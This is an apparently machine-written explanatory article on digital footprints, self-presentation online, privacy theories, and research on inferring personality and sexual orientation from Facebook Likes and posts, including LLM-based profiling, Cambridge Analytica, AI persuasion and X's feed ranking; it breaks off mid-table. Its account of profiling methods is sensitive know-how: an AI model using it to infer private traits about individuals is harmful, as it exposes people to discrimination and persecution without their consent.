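# Digital footprints and online self-presentation: how AI systems profile people and personalise what they see

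## How presenting oneself online produces data

A digital footprint is all the data a person's life leaves in digital systems, whether the person, a device or someone else supplied it. It includes posts, photographs, search histories, location records and conversations with AI assistants. Much of it comes from self-presentation, the things people do to shape the impression others form of them, such as choosing a profile picture, wording a caption or deciding not to post something because an employer might read it. Decades before social media existed, sociologists studied self-presentation as something people did in front of other people. Companies and governments now also run the resulting data through AI systems, which sort people, predict their behaviour and select what they see.

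### Performing for an audience

The best-known account of self-presentation is the sociologist Erving Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), which compares social life to the theatre. Goffman defines a person's performance as everything they do on a given occasion that influences the others present. Those others are the audience, and the performance changes depending on who they are. *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately* (Marwick and boyd, 2011) illustrates this with a workplace, where people are "frontstage" in the offices and meeting rooms and talk more candidly "backstage", over drinks after work. Performing in this sense does not require deceit; someone who swears among friends and keeps quiet at a funeral is performing in both places.

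In passages reprinted in New Learning Online's *Goffman on the Presentation of Self*, Goffman distinguishes two kinds of expression. People "give" an expression when they deliberately state something, usually in words. They "give off" an expression when others infer something from their behaviour or appearance, such as a blush, an expensive coat or a glance at the clock. Observers know that people like to appear in a good light, so they check what is easy to control against what is hard to control. For example, a guest watches the host's face when the host claims to be delighted. Some performers, knowing this, learn to manage their faces. Goffman calls the result an "information game", a potentially endless cycle of concealment and discovery, and he holds that the performer's counter-moves restore the symmetry between the two sides.

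People present themselves differently to different audiences, which physical walls and working hours mostly keep apart without anyone's effort. On a social media site, a single post can reach friends, parents, colleagues and strangers together, and a person with one account under one name can't present themselves differently to each group. This merging of audiences is called context collapse, and it had already happened in broadcasting. The Black Power advocate Stokely Carmichael used one style with black audiences and another with white ones, but on television he had to address both at once. He chose the style he used with black audiences and alienated white viewers.

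Marwick and boyd asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their tweets and what they would never tweet about. They received 226 responses from 181 people. Some respondents said they wrote for friends or fans, and some said they wrote only for themselves. Others censored themselves with a "nightmare reader" in mind, the most sensitive person who might see their tweets, such as a parent, partner or boss. One respondent would not post anything unfit for a mother, an employer or a professor. Marwick and boyd did not seek a representative sample, so we can't tell from the responses how common these habits are.

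### When part of the audience is a computer system

Goffman's theory covers people in each other's physical presence. In *Dramaturgical frameworks and interactionism*, Smith (2021) counts this strict limit among the reasons Goffman's book is important. Such an encounter ends when people leave the room, whereas a post stays on a server. The internet researcher Bernie Hogan therefore proposed in 2010 that posting resembles an exhibition more than a performance. According to the blog post *Me* (2024), Hogan argues that a site stores what people submit, and its software then filters and orders the material for each audience.

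People who post on a site that uses recommendation algorithms have little way of knowing who will see their posts. DeVito (2020), in *Presenting the Self on Unstable Ground*, describes users who form folk theories, or informal guesses about how the algorithm works, and adapt to those guesses. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026), a study of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, also treats recommendation algorithms as adding to users' uncertainty about their audience.

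The software is also an audience. People have more control over the expressions they give when they write online, since they can take an hour over a sentence. That is why Joseph Walther's "hyperpersonal" model, as *Value Faces* (2026) recounts it, predicts more deliberately tailored performances online than face to face. Meanwhile, the software logs the expressions they give off, such as how long they linger over a photograph, what they search for at three in the morning, and how soon they reply to whom. Goffman's symmetry fails here. A host can tell from a guest's raised eyebrow that the performance isn't working, but a user gets no such warning of what a platform has recorded or concluded, and can adjust only by guessing.

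Browsing histories are the extreme case, because people who look something up are mostly not presenting themselves to anyone. The legal scholar Neil Richards calls a browsing record "a partial transcript of the operation of a human mind", as quoted in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius's (2014) doctoral thesis on advertising and European law.

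Storage also keeps a performance available after its occasion has passed. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, interviewed 12 people about managing their privacy across apps and then surveyed 116 about possible tools. They describe someone who once posted freely, has since changed their mind, and must now review thousands of posts on several platforms. The three tools respondents ranked highest all dealt with material people had already shared. The European Court of Human Rights has held that storing data about someone's private life is an interference in itself, whatever happens to the data later. That ruling concerned DNA in a police database, however, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that the court has not treated all processing of personal data as an interference.

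It is harder to establish whether people behave differently when only software is observing them. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that tracking may deter people from reading about an illness or a political cause (lawyers call this a chilling effect), but presents it chiefly as a risk. There is more direct evidence about human observers. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) examined people who share an AI chatbot account and can see each other's questions. Participants avoided some topics and wrote more politely, and some polished their English prompts so that the others would think well of them. Because they were thinking of their co-users, the study doesn't establish what people do when only a company's software processes what they type.

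### Volunteered, observed and inferred data, and data from other people

The World Economic Forum's *Personal Data* (2011) sorts personal data by how it comes about:

- **Volunteered data** is what people create and explicitly share, such as a social network profile.
- **Observed data** comes from recording what people do. The Forum's example is the location of a mobile phone.
- **Inferred data** is what analysis of the other two yields, such as a credit score.

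The Forum's categories leave out who supplied the data, which matters for self-presentation. Friends upload group photographs, and relatives let apps copy their address books. The problem is older than the internet. Before Kodak brought out its snap camera in the late 19th century, people had to hold still for a picture, so a photographer needed their cooperation. Afterwards a stranger could photograph them unnoticed. Data from other people overlaps with these categories, since a friend's comment is data the friend volunteered. It still needs its own name because the person it describes may have had no part in producing it.

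A single post can produce both data that the user volunteers and data that the platform observes. In an invented example, Nadia posts a photograph of herself and three friends at a restaurant in Seville, with the caption "Ten days, no alarm clock". She volunteers the picture, the caption and the city tag. The platform observes the upload time, her phone model and the seven times she reopens the app that evening to see who has reacted.

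Its software can use all this to infer things that Nadia never stated. The restaurant and the length of the holiday suggest her income. Because three of the people at the table have wine and Nadia has water, a system might conclude that she is pregnant, that her religion forbids alcohol, or that she used to drink too much, although she may just have been driving. Privacy International's *Data Is Power* makes the general point that profiling can infer highly sensitive details from data that looks uninteresting, and that these details may or may not be accurate.

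Then an aunt comments under the photograph: "So glad the treatment is behind you!" Nadia hadn't told anyone on the platform about any treatment. She can delete the comment, but by then other people have read it and the platform has stored it. Nadia has done something similar to her three friends by publishing their faces and whereabouts. Even if one of them had switched off location sharing on every app, her post still revealed where that friend was. Xu and Li make the related point that people who have disabled location sharing still reveal where they are through what they post themselves.

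The aunt's comment is also what regulators call special-category data, which the EU's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), treats more strictly. *What is special category data?*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Organisations may process such data only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The boundary is hard to enforce because a system may infer something about a person's health or religion from a picture that mentions neither, as with Nadia's glass of water.

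### Profiling, personalisation and the loop between them

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict their work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. The Article 29 Working Party, a European advisory body on data protection, divides profiling into three stages in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), following the Council of Europe. An organisation collects data, uses software to search it for correlations, and then applies a correlation to an individual.

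A company might gather the posts and purchases of a million people and use software to find that those who photograph restaurant meals abroad in term time tend to have no children and to spend heavily on travel. Nadia has posted one such photograph, so the company classes her as a childless traveller. This conclusion comes almost entirely from data about strangers who resemble her statistically, and it could easily be wrong about her even if the correlation is sound.

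The definition of profiling covers more than prediction. According to the Article 29 Working Party, simply classifying people by age, sex or height could count. The Working Party also counts the work of data brokers, companies that sell data on people they have no direct dealings with, when they sort those people into segments for clients. A speeding fine based only on camera evidence does not necessarily involve profiling, but it would if the authorities monitored the driver's habits over time and used them to set the amount. A process can still be profiling when a human takes part in it.

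All of this relies on the term "personal data", whose definition the EU has been debating in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. They took that position into negotiations over the final text.

Personalisation means choosing content, advertising or answers for one person based on a profile. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's example, someone who often visits websites about cars and football and then books a flight to Amsterdam sees an advertisement for tickets to watch the local club, Ajax. Many people prefer relevant advertisements to random ones and appreciate a bookshop's recommendations, and advertising pays for services that cost them no money.

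Personalisation changes the data a platform collects next. A footprint feeds a profile, the profile determines what a person sees, the person reacts, and the reaction becomes part of the footprint. Suppose a platform has marked Nadia as a traveller and shows her 80 posts about travel and 20 about gardening. She likes both equally and opens one in ten of each. The log then holds eight travel clicks and two gardening clicks, so software that only counts clicks will record a preference for travel and show her more of it. Dividing clicks by the number of posts shown would remove that error, but no calculation on those clicks could reveal her interest in chess if the feed never included any posts about it.

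Self-presentation is also part of the loop. If Nadia's holiday pictures attract more attention than her pictures of tomatoes, she may well post more holiday pictures. One of Marwick and boyd's respondents had noticed that a controversial tweet tended to bring in a few more followers, and Marwick and boyd observe that users often learn to present what is well received. After a year, a profile of Nadia reflects both her tastes and the platform's earlier choices, with no obvious way to separate them. The Article 29 Working Party warns that profiling can lock people into a category and restrict them to their suggested preferences. How often and how tightly it does so depends on the system and needs to be measured case by case.

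### Three accounts of privacy

People who object to this tend to say that it invades their privacy, but they do not all mean the same thing. Zuiderveen Borgesius, borrowing from the researcher Seda Gürses, distinguishes three accounts of privacy and does not choose between them, because each brings out a different aspect of the problem.

The oldest account of privacy treats it as limited access, meaning that other people should not be able to see, reach or disturb someone beyond a certain point. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote its founding text in 1890, partly in reaction to the new cameras, and defended "the right to be let alone". The account fits a paparazzo with a long lens well, but it fits Nadia's photograph badly because she published it. People constantly disclose things to make friends or get a service, and still expect some restraint from those they tell. The account is also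 too broad. As the philosopher Anita Allen pointed out, punching someone in the nose fails to let them alone, but nobody would call it a privacy violation. The account also doesn't specify how much access is too much.

In the late 1960s, as states and large organisations began to gather records on computers, Alan Westin redefined privacy as people's claim to control when, how and to what extent others learn about them. This definition fits the photograph better, since Nadia may want her friends to see it but not her employer. It also explains why secret files alarm people. British construction companies once used a blacklist to deny jobs to workers they considered troublesome, and those workers had no say in what it contained. European data protection law draws heavily on Westin's account.

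Control over personal data is hard to define and harder to exercise. Nobody has full control, since tax offices, for example, require people to hand over data. In practice, the idea leads to requests for consent, and many people click "I agree" to whatever appears on the screen. Deleting her photograph would not change the correlation that put Nadia among the childless travellers, because a company derived it from data about a million other people. The legal scholar Paul Schwartz raises a deeper objection, that the processing of personal data itself shapes people's capacity to decide for themselves. If a feed has influenced what Nadia wants, asking her what she wants is no longer an independent check on the feed.

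Philip Agre's 1998 account starts from there, defining privacy as "freedom from unreasonable constraints on the construction of one's identity". Identity here covers both the image others have of a person and the person's self-image, and a profile can affect either. A recruiter who sees Nadia labelled as a likely mother-to-be may form a view of her before they meet. Seeing prams fill her feed for months may also affect how she sees herself. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives a political example, in which a website that classifies a visitor as conservative and shows them mainly conservative material might shift their opinions without their noticing. Of the three accounts, Agre's is closest to Goffman's because it treats managing an impression as part of what privacy protects.

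Almost everything in this definition of privacy depends on the word "unreasonable". Parents, schools and newspaper editors all constrain who a person becomes, mostly without violating anyone's privacy. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of retouched photographs in the media that make some people think they are too fat or too thin. Such photographs may well constrain how people build their identities, perhaps even unreasonably, but they involve no data about the people affected.

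## Predicting personality from Facebook Likes and posts

Much of the evidence on what software can infer from a digital footprint comes from myPersonality, a Facebook application that ran from 2007 to 2012. It gave people real psychological tests, showed them their results immediately, and invited them to donate their profiles, Likes and status updates to research. Researchers could then compare each person's test answers with what they had liked and written.

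Most of this research uses the Big Five, the standard five traits in personality psychology. Openness is a preference for novelty over convention. Conscientiousness covers self-discipline and reliability, extraversion is how much someone seeks company and excitement, agreeableness is roughly warmth towards others, and neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. Each trait is a scale, and most people score near the middle. The scores come from people's own ratings of how well a list of statements describes them.

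### From Likes to a trait score

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 volunteers from the United States. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 items, such as bands, brands and slogans, that users could show approval of by clicking Like. A cell held 1 if the user had liked the item and 0 otherwise. Only about 10 million of the 3.3 billion cells held a 1.

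They then compressed the table using singular value decomposition, which finds patterns in which columns tend to fill up together. If people who like one heavy metal band usually like several others, a single number can stand in for much of that information. Each user ended up with 100 such numbers, called components. Finally, linear regression found the weights that best turned the components into a trait score:

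predicted score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the user's components, and α and the βs are the weights. The researchers fitted the weights on nine-tenths of the users, predicted the scores of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted everyone's. This way, they never predicted a user's score with weights fitted on that user's own questionnaire.

Accuracy was measured by the correlation (r) between predicted and actual scores, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. The correlation was .43 for openness and .40 for extraversion. It was about .3 for the other three traits, since *Toward Psychoinformatics* gives .29 as the lowest of the five. Likes predicted age much better (.75) and satisfaction with life worse (.17).

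Kosinski and colleagues point out that the figure for openness is close to .50, the correlation between people's scores when they took the same openness questionnaire twice. Likes therefore predicted someone's score almost as well as an earlier score would have. This is partly because the questionnaire was short, with 20 items for all five traits, and its scores were not very repeatable.

Some of the most informative Likes had no obvious connection with what they predicted. "Curly Fries", "Thunderstorms" and "Science" were among the best predictors of high intelligence. In Goffman's terms, a user who likes "Curly Fries" gives one expression (a taste in snacks) and unintentionally gives off another (intelligence), which only a computer with thousands of other people's test results can detect. This makes the impression hard to manage. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the study labelled as gay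 had liked an explicitly gay page. Its predictions relied on popular but less telling Likes, such as "Britney Spears", so avoiding explicit pages would have protected these users very little.

The study's most quoted figure is that its model could tell gay men from straight men in 88% of cases. This means that if you picked one man at random from each group, the model would rank them in the right order 88% of the time, not that it classified 88% of men correctly. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay, which makes identifying them much harder. If the model's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, a cut-off that is right about 80% of each group would flag about 34 of the 43 gay men and 194 of the 957 straight men in every 1,000. About 85% of the men flagged would be straight. In a country that persecutes gay people, such a list would endanger everyone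 on it, and Kosinski and colleagues warn that even incorrect predictions could threaten someone's freedom or life.

Wu Youyou and colleagues then compared software with people in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). Their 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated .56 with the volunteers' own scores, against .49 for ratings by their Facebook friends. According to the University of Cambridge, the software needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

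The software's and friends' judgments were both compared with how people described themselves, which may have favoured the software. Someone who thinks of herself as adventurous may like pages about mountaineering and also describe herself as adventurous on a questionnaire, while a friend who has been on holiday with her remembers that she stayed by the hotel pool. But the software's judgments also predicted outcomes such as substance use and physical health better than the friends' did, so the Likes seem to have carried some information beyond people's image of themselves.

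### What language models changed

The Likes method needs thousands of people who have both shared their data and completed a questionnaire. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, can draw inferences from what people write without such a dataset. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 200 most recent status updates from each of 1,000 adult myPersonality users, in batches of 20. They simply asked the models for a rating from 1 to 5 on each trait, then averaged the ratings over the batches and over three repetitions.

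The ratings correlated with self-reported scores at .27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4, an average of .29. Models that other researchers had trained specifically for the task had averaged .37. The LLMs were somewhat less accurate, but anyone with access to them and a few hundred posts could now try to infer someone's personality. Most of the correlations came close to their maximum well before the models had processed all 200 updates. The models' errors were larger for men than for women on several traits, although they ranked people about equally well within each gender.

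In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o on two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italian users. Even when they combined the two models' ratings from several points in time, the correlations with self-reports were only .18 to .31. The table compares these results with earlier ones, including Azucar and colleagues' meta-analysis of pre-LLM research, as reported in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*.

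| Trait | Likes: Kosinski and colleagues | Various footprints: Azucar and colleagues | Status updates, GPT-4: Peters and Matz | Posts, two LLMs: Marengo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .43 | .39 | .33 | .31 |
| Conscientiousness | about .3 | .35 | .26 | .23 |
| Extraversion | .40 | .40 | .32 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | about .3 | .29 | .32 | .24 |
| Neuroticism | about .3 | .33 | .29 | .18 |

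The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the samples and questionnaires differ. Marengo and colleagues used a ten-item questionnaire, and shorter questionnaires usually give noisier scores and so lower correlations. Still, nothing in the table suggests that LLMs are much more accurate than earlier methods.

The two LLMs' ratings matched each other far more closely than they matched the users' own. They correlated with each other at .58 for neuroticism and .83 for extraversion, while the LLMs' combined ratings correlated with the users' self-ratings at .18 and .27. Both models may have been picking up how users present themselves in public, where a shy person may come across as lively, or they may rely on the same stereotypes about what a lively person writes. In both cases, agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right about someone.

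Results are more mixed when people talk freely instead of posting. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* describes a study of more than 160 people who recorded short daily video diaries or spoke their passing thoughts aloud. The researchers had models such as ChatGPT and Claude read each person's words and answer a personality questionnaire as that person would. The models' answers were very similar to the speakers' own, and predicted their stress levels, their social behaviour and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis.

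The university says that the models in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, by Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, often judged personality better than friends or family did. It also says that the study did not make that comparison itself, so the claim must rest on figures from other research. A follow-up, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, uses one-minute diaries to examine whether the same kind of material reveals mental health problems. If it does, an ordinary diary would become a source of special-category data.

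Two other studies had less encouraging results. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, used transcripts of interviews of about 15 minutes with 518 adults. They tried direct prompts, step-by-step reasoning and models trained on the task, and no correlation reached .26. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that untrained LLMs were the worst at scoring open-ended answers, while more customised models did better. The kind of material may explain the gap between these results and Michigan's, but the amount of text can't, since a 15-minute interview contains plenty. A diary kept for days captures moods and habits that a single conversation with a trained interviewer leaves out, and people speaking their thoughts aloud are probably not performing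 for an audience as they do on Facebook.

An LLM that can browse the web can find a person's posts itself. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave models only usernames on X (formerly Twitter) and asked for each person's age group, gender, social class and politics. They used 1,384 real accounts, whose owners had shared their usernames and personal details in a 2018 survey. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did best on gender, and were right more than half the time on every question, except for o3 on politics.

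Alizadeh and colleagues describe this as well above chance, but chance is a lenient standard here. One of the four age groups covered ages 25 to 64, and the middle category for class combined three of the survey's five answers. A program that always answered "adult" and "middle class" would probably also have been right on those questions more than half the time.

The researchers also created 48 fake accounts, and X suspended 21 of them. Only a name and a profile picture remained visible on the suspended accounts, but the models still inferred gender and politics about as accurately as before. This suggests that they relied partly on names and faces rather than on anything the person had written. The test was too small to confirm this, and newer models have since replaced them. But the models that could browse X never refused to profile someone, and Alizadeh and colleagues want AI companies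 to restrict the capability to approved research. Related methods infer personal details from pseudonymous text, or personality from profile photographs.

### What a correlation of .29 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. The square of .29 is about .08, so the ratings in Peters and Matz's study account for about 8% of the variation in people's trait scores. The remaining 92% comes from everything the ratings missed, including errors in the questionnaire.

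It may be easier to think about how often a guess puts someone on the right side of the median. Suppose a system rates Nadia, the holidaymaker from Seville, as more extraverted than most people. If predicted and actual scores are both normally distributed with correlation r, the probability that they fall on the same side of the median is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

This formula has a geometric explanation. Two lines cross at the origin at an angle θ, where cos θ = r, and a point is picked at random from a round cloud centred on the origin. The point's position along one line represents the predicted score, and its position along the other represents the actual score. The scores have opposite signs only if the point falls in one of two wedges, each of angle θ. Together, the wedges take up θ/π of the full circle, so the signs agree with probability 1 − θ/π, as the formula gives.

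For r = .29, the answer is about 59%. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. For other correlations in this section, it comes to:

- 56% for .18, Marengo and colleagues' result for neuroticism
- 64% for .43, the result for openness from Likes
- 66% for .49, the Facebook friends in Youyou and colleagues' study
- 69% for .56, the software in the same study

The software's celebrated victory over people's friends thus amounts to about three more correct guesses in every hundred.

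Predictions are more accurate at the extremes. Among the tenth of people whom a system with r = .29 rates as most extraverted, about 70% are actually above the median. The score can't be used to identify the other 30%.

### Why a weak guess can still pay

Personality predictions can increase an advertiser's sales even if they are wrong about Nadia. Suppose a company has one advertisement for extraverts and another for introverts, and will show each of a million people one of them. In this invented example, 120 in every 100,000 people buy the product if the advertisement matches their personality, and 80 if it doesn't. If the company assigns the advertisements at random, it can expect 1,000 sales. If it uses predictions that are right 59% of the time, it can expect about 1,036. If it knew everyone's personality, it could expect 1,200.

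Those 36 extra sales are worth having only if the predictions cost almost nothing, and software now makes predictions very cheap. A wrong guess also does the advertiser little harm, since the person scrolls past the advertisement. Wrong guesses matter more when an employer rejects applicants because of a personality score. Four in ten guesses would be wrong, and the people affected may never find out why they didn't get an interview.

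### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, promised to use this kind of prediction in American elections. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge who also ran his own company, launched a personality quiz app on Facebook, which about 270,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data, including Likes, on the friends of anyone who installed them, unless those friends had blocked this in their settings. Facebook later estimated that the app might have taken data on up to 87 million people.

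The scheme needed both the quiz-takers and their friends. Quiz-takers provided the trait scores needed to train a model like Kosinski and colleagues', and their friends' Likes let Kogan apply the model to people who had never taken a test. Kogan passed the results to Cambridge Analytica's parent group. The quiz-takers had at least clicked a button to agree, although the purpose was not what it appeared to be. Almost none of their friends had agreed to anything, and most had probably never heard of the quiz.

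The story became a worldwide scandal in March 2018, when the Observer and The New York Times published the account of a former employee, Christopher Wylie. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Facebook £500,000 that October, the most the law then allowed. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook over its wider handling of users' privacy. The commission also found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the quiz-takers by telling them that the app would not collect their names or other identifying information, when it collected Facebook user IDs that linked to their profiles.

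There is much less evidence that the targeting worked. Cambridge Analytica's executives told The New York Times in 2017 that they had not used personality profiles in Donald Trump's campaign. Kogan later told legislators that his scores were too inaccurate to be much use for targeting individuals. The Information Commissioner's Office told Parliament in October 2020 that the company had mostly used commonly available techniques, and that some of its staff had doubted the accuracy of its predictions.

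Some reports claimed that a 2016 presidential campaign had used psychological profiles to keep people from voting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, mention these reports but call their truth uncertain. Peters and Matz, however, cite the affair among the evidence that psychological insights can easily sway opinions. The regulators' findings don't support that claim. Regulators found that a company took the data of tens of millions of people without permission, which was wrong whether or not it changed any votes.

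### Do personality-matched advertisements work?

Matz and colleagues tested the idea directly in three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes but not by their personality, so the researchers used myPersonality data to find Likes typical of each end of a trait. For example, liking "Stargate" or "Computers" was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. They then showed each audience both matching and mismatching advertisements.

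The first campaign promoted a British beauty retailer to women. Among the 1.58 million people who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality, 238 bought something, compared with 152 of the 1.55 million who saw a mismatched one. The purchase rate was therefore 1.54 times as high for matched advertisements, which became the paper's headline figure of up to 50% more purchases. The difference was about 53 purchases per million people, and 99.99% of those who saw the advertisements bought nothing.

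The other campaigns had smaller effects. In one, people were 1.31 times as likely to install a crossword app after seeing a matching advertisement, but the difference came mainly from people low in openness. In the third, for a puzzle game, a message written for introverts ("Phew! Hard day?") led to about 1.2 times as many installs per person reached as the company's usual message. That campaign compared only two messages on one audience, so the new message could have done better simply because it was a better advertisement. Matz and colleagues report further analyses that count against that explanation.

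Dean Eckles and colleagues objected more generally that Facebook did not show the advertisements at random. An advertiser chooses a target audience, but Facebook's software then selects who within that audience sees each advertisement, based partly on its predictions of who will respond. The women who saw the extraverted advertisement might therefore have differed from those who saw the introverted one in ways that had nothing to do with the message. Showing both advertisements to both audiences rules out some explanations, such as one advertisement being better for everyone, but not the possibility that Facebook found likelier buyers when the advertisement matched the audience's personality.

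In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such software could distort field studies in general, but argued that it was unlikely to explain their pattern of results. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) provided much better evidence on the general point in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, which examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers on Meta's platforms compared two or more versions of a campaign. They checked whether the people who saw each version were alike in age, gender, activity and the 72 numbers that Meta's advertising software uses to summarise each user.

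In 22% of the comparisons, the groups differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In Meta's other main type of test, which compares people eligible for an advertisement with a random group who cannot see it, only 0.16% of comparisons exceeded that threshold. Four of the five authors work for Meta, and they describe the uneven delivery as intentional because it shows advertisers how a campaign would perform in practice. That may suit advertisers, but it is a serious problem for psychologists who want to know whether the wording made the difference. Making the campaigns' settings identical greatly reduced the imbalance, although only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest conditions.

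These tests took place eight years after Matz and colleagues published, and can't show what happened in their campaigns. But the beauty campaign's own numbers give two reasons for caution. The first is that matching made no difference to clicks, with 0.33% of people clicking in both groups. The whole effect arose among people who had already clicked through to the retailer's website. A well-matched message might conceivably have put them in the mood to buy, but the result would look the same if matched and mismatched advertisements had attracted different people to click.

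Second, the effect is large for such a crude method. The researchers inferred each person's personality from a single Like. If those Likes put 70% of people on the right side of the scale, a simple calculation like the one for the invented company implies that an advertisement that truly matched someone's personality made them more than three times as likely to buy as a mismatched one. Even the bottom of the study's confidence interval, a ratio of 1.25, would require a factor of about 1.8. This is possible, since Likes from the extremes pick out people who differ more than average, but it is a large effect to attribute to the wording of a cosmetics advertisement. The experiments provide reasonable evidence that matching can help to sell things, but the true size of the effect is unclear.

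### Personal data and persuasion by AI

Generative AI removed another obstacle, the cost of writing a different message for each kind of person. It can also match existing messages to people. A 2025 article, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, used a language model to estimate how strongly political advertisements would appeal to people high or low in openness. The advertisements came from a pool of 1,552 that had run on Facebook in Britain. Some participants saw a pop-up warning that an advertisement might be targeting them. Advertisements matched to participants' personalities kept a persuasive advantage despite the warnings, which suggests that transparency labels will not be enough.

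In a conversation, the model can adapt its arguments as it goes. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it did not differ significantly from human debaters. A significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in another don't by themselves establish how much the personal data added, though the benefit looks large for so little data.

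A far larger set of experiments found that personalising a model's arguments added little to their persuasiveness. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and more than 700 political issues. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to increased its persuasive effect by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to pack its answers with facts and evidence, made much more difference, but greater persuasiveness tended to come with less accurate claims.

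Hackenburg and colleagues' study deserves more weight because it was larger and varied personalisation separately from other techniques. It suggests that a good argument persuades many different kinds of people, so a campaign may gain more from a better model than from a better profile. Both studies, though, relied mainly on demographic details and opinions that participants gave the researchers. Neither tested a model given years of someone's posts or private conversations.

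## How X, TikTok and Instagram turn behaviour into a feed

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user by predicting how the user will react to them. The user's reaction moments later shows whether the prediction was correct, so the system doesn't need questionnaires, which were needed in the research that predicted personality from Facebook Likes.

How much outsiders know about this process depends on the platform. X has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. TikTok has not, so researchers study its feed using automated accounts and data that users donate. Instagram doesn't publish its code either, but it now shows users a written list of some of what it has inferred about them and lets them edit it.

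### From a list of actions to a ranked feed

X published its current code in January 2026 and a major update in May. According to the accompanying documentation (X, 2026), when a user opens the feed, the software fetches their engagement history, such as the posts they have recently liked, replied to or shared. It also fetches context, such as whom they follow, their IP address and which posts it has already shown them.

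Next, X's software collects candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. It finds others from across X by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers. One neural network converts the user's history into an embedding, and another converts each post into one. The software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and a higher total means a better match.

Real embeddings are long (the small model that X released in May uses 256 numbers), but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. If Nadia, who posted the holiday photograph from Seville, has the embedding (0.9, 0.2), a post about night trains with the embedding (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A post about pruning tomatoes, at (0.1, 0.9), scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the post about trains is more likely to become a candidate. In a real system, nobody assigns the meaning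 "travel" to the first number or "gardening" to the second. Training sets the numbers to whatever values make the predictions accurate.

The software then discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from muted accounts or contain muted words. A second model ranks what remains. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a model by its sister company xAI. It uses the user's history to predict how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on a post. Eleven of them are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, sharing, expanding a photo, lingering on the post or following its author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", blocking its author, muting its author and reporting the post.

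Finally, a formula combines the 15 probabilities into one score:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + w₁₅ × P(action 15)

The weights (w₁ to w₁₅) are positive for actions such as liking and negative for actions such as blocking. The table ranks two posts for Nadia using three of the actions. All the weights and probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | "Sunrise over Cádiz" | "Tourists are ruining Seville" |
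|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 12% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| Block the author | −20 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| **Score** | | **0.15** | **0.21** |

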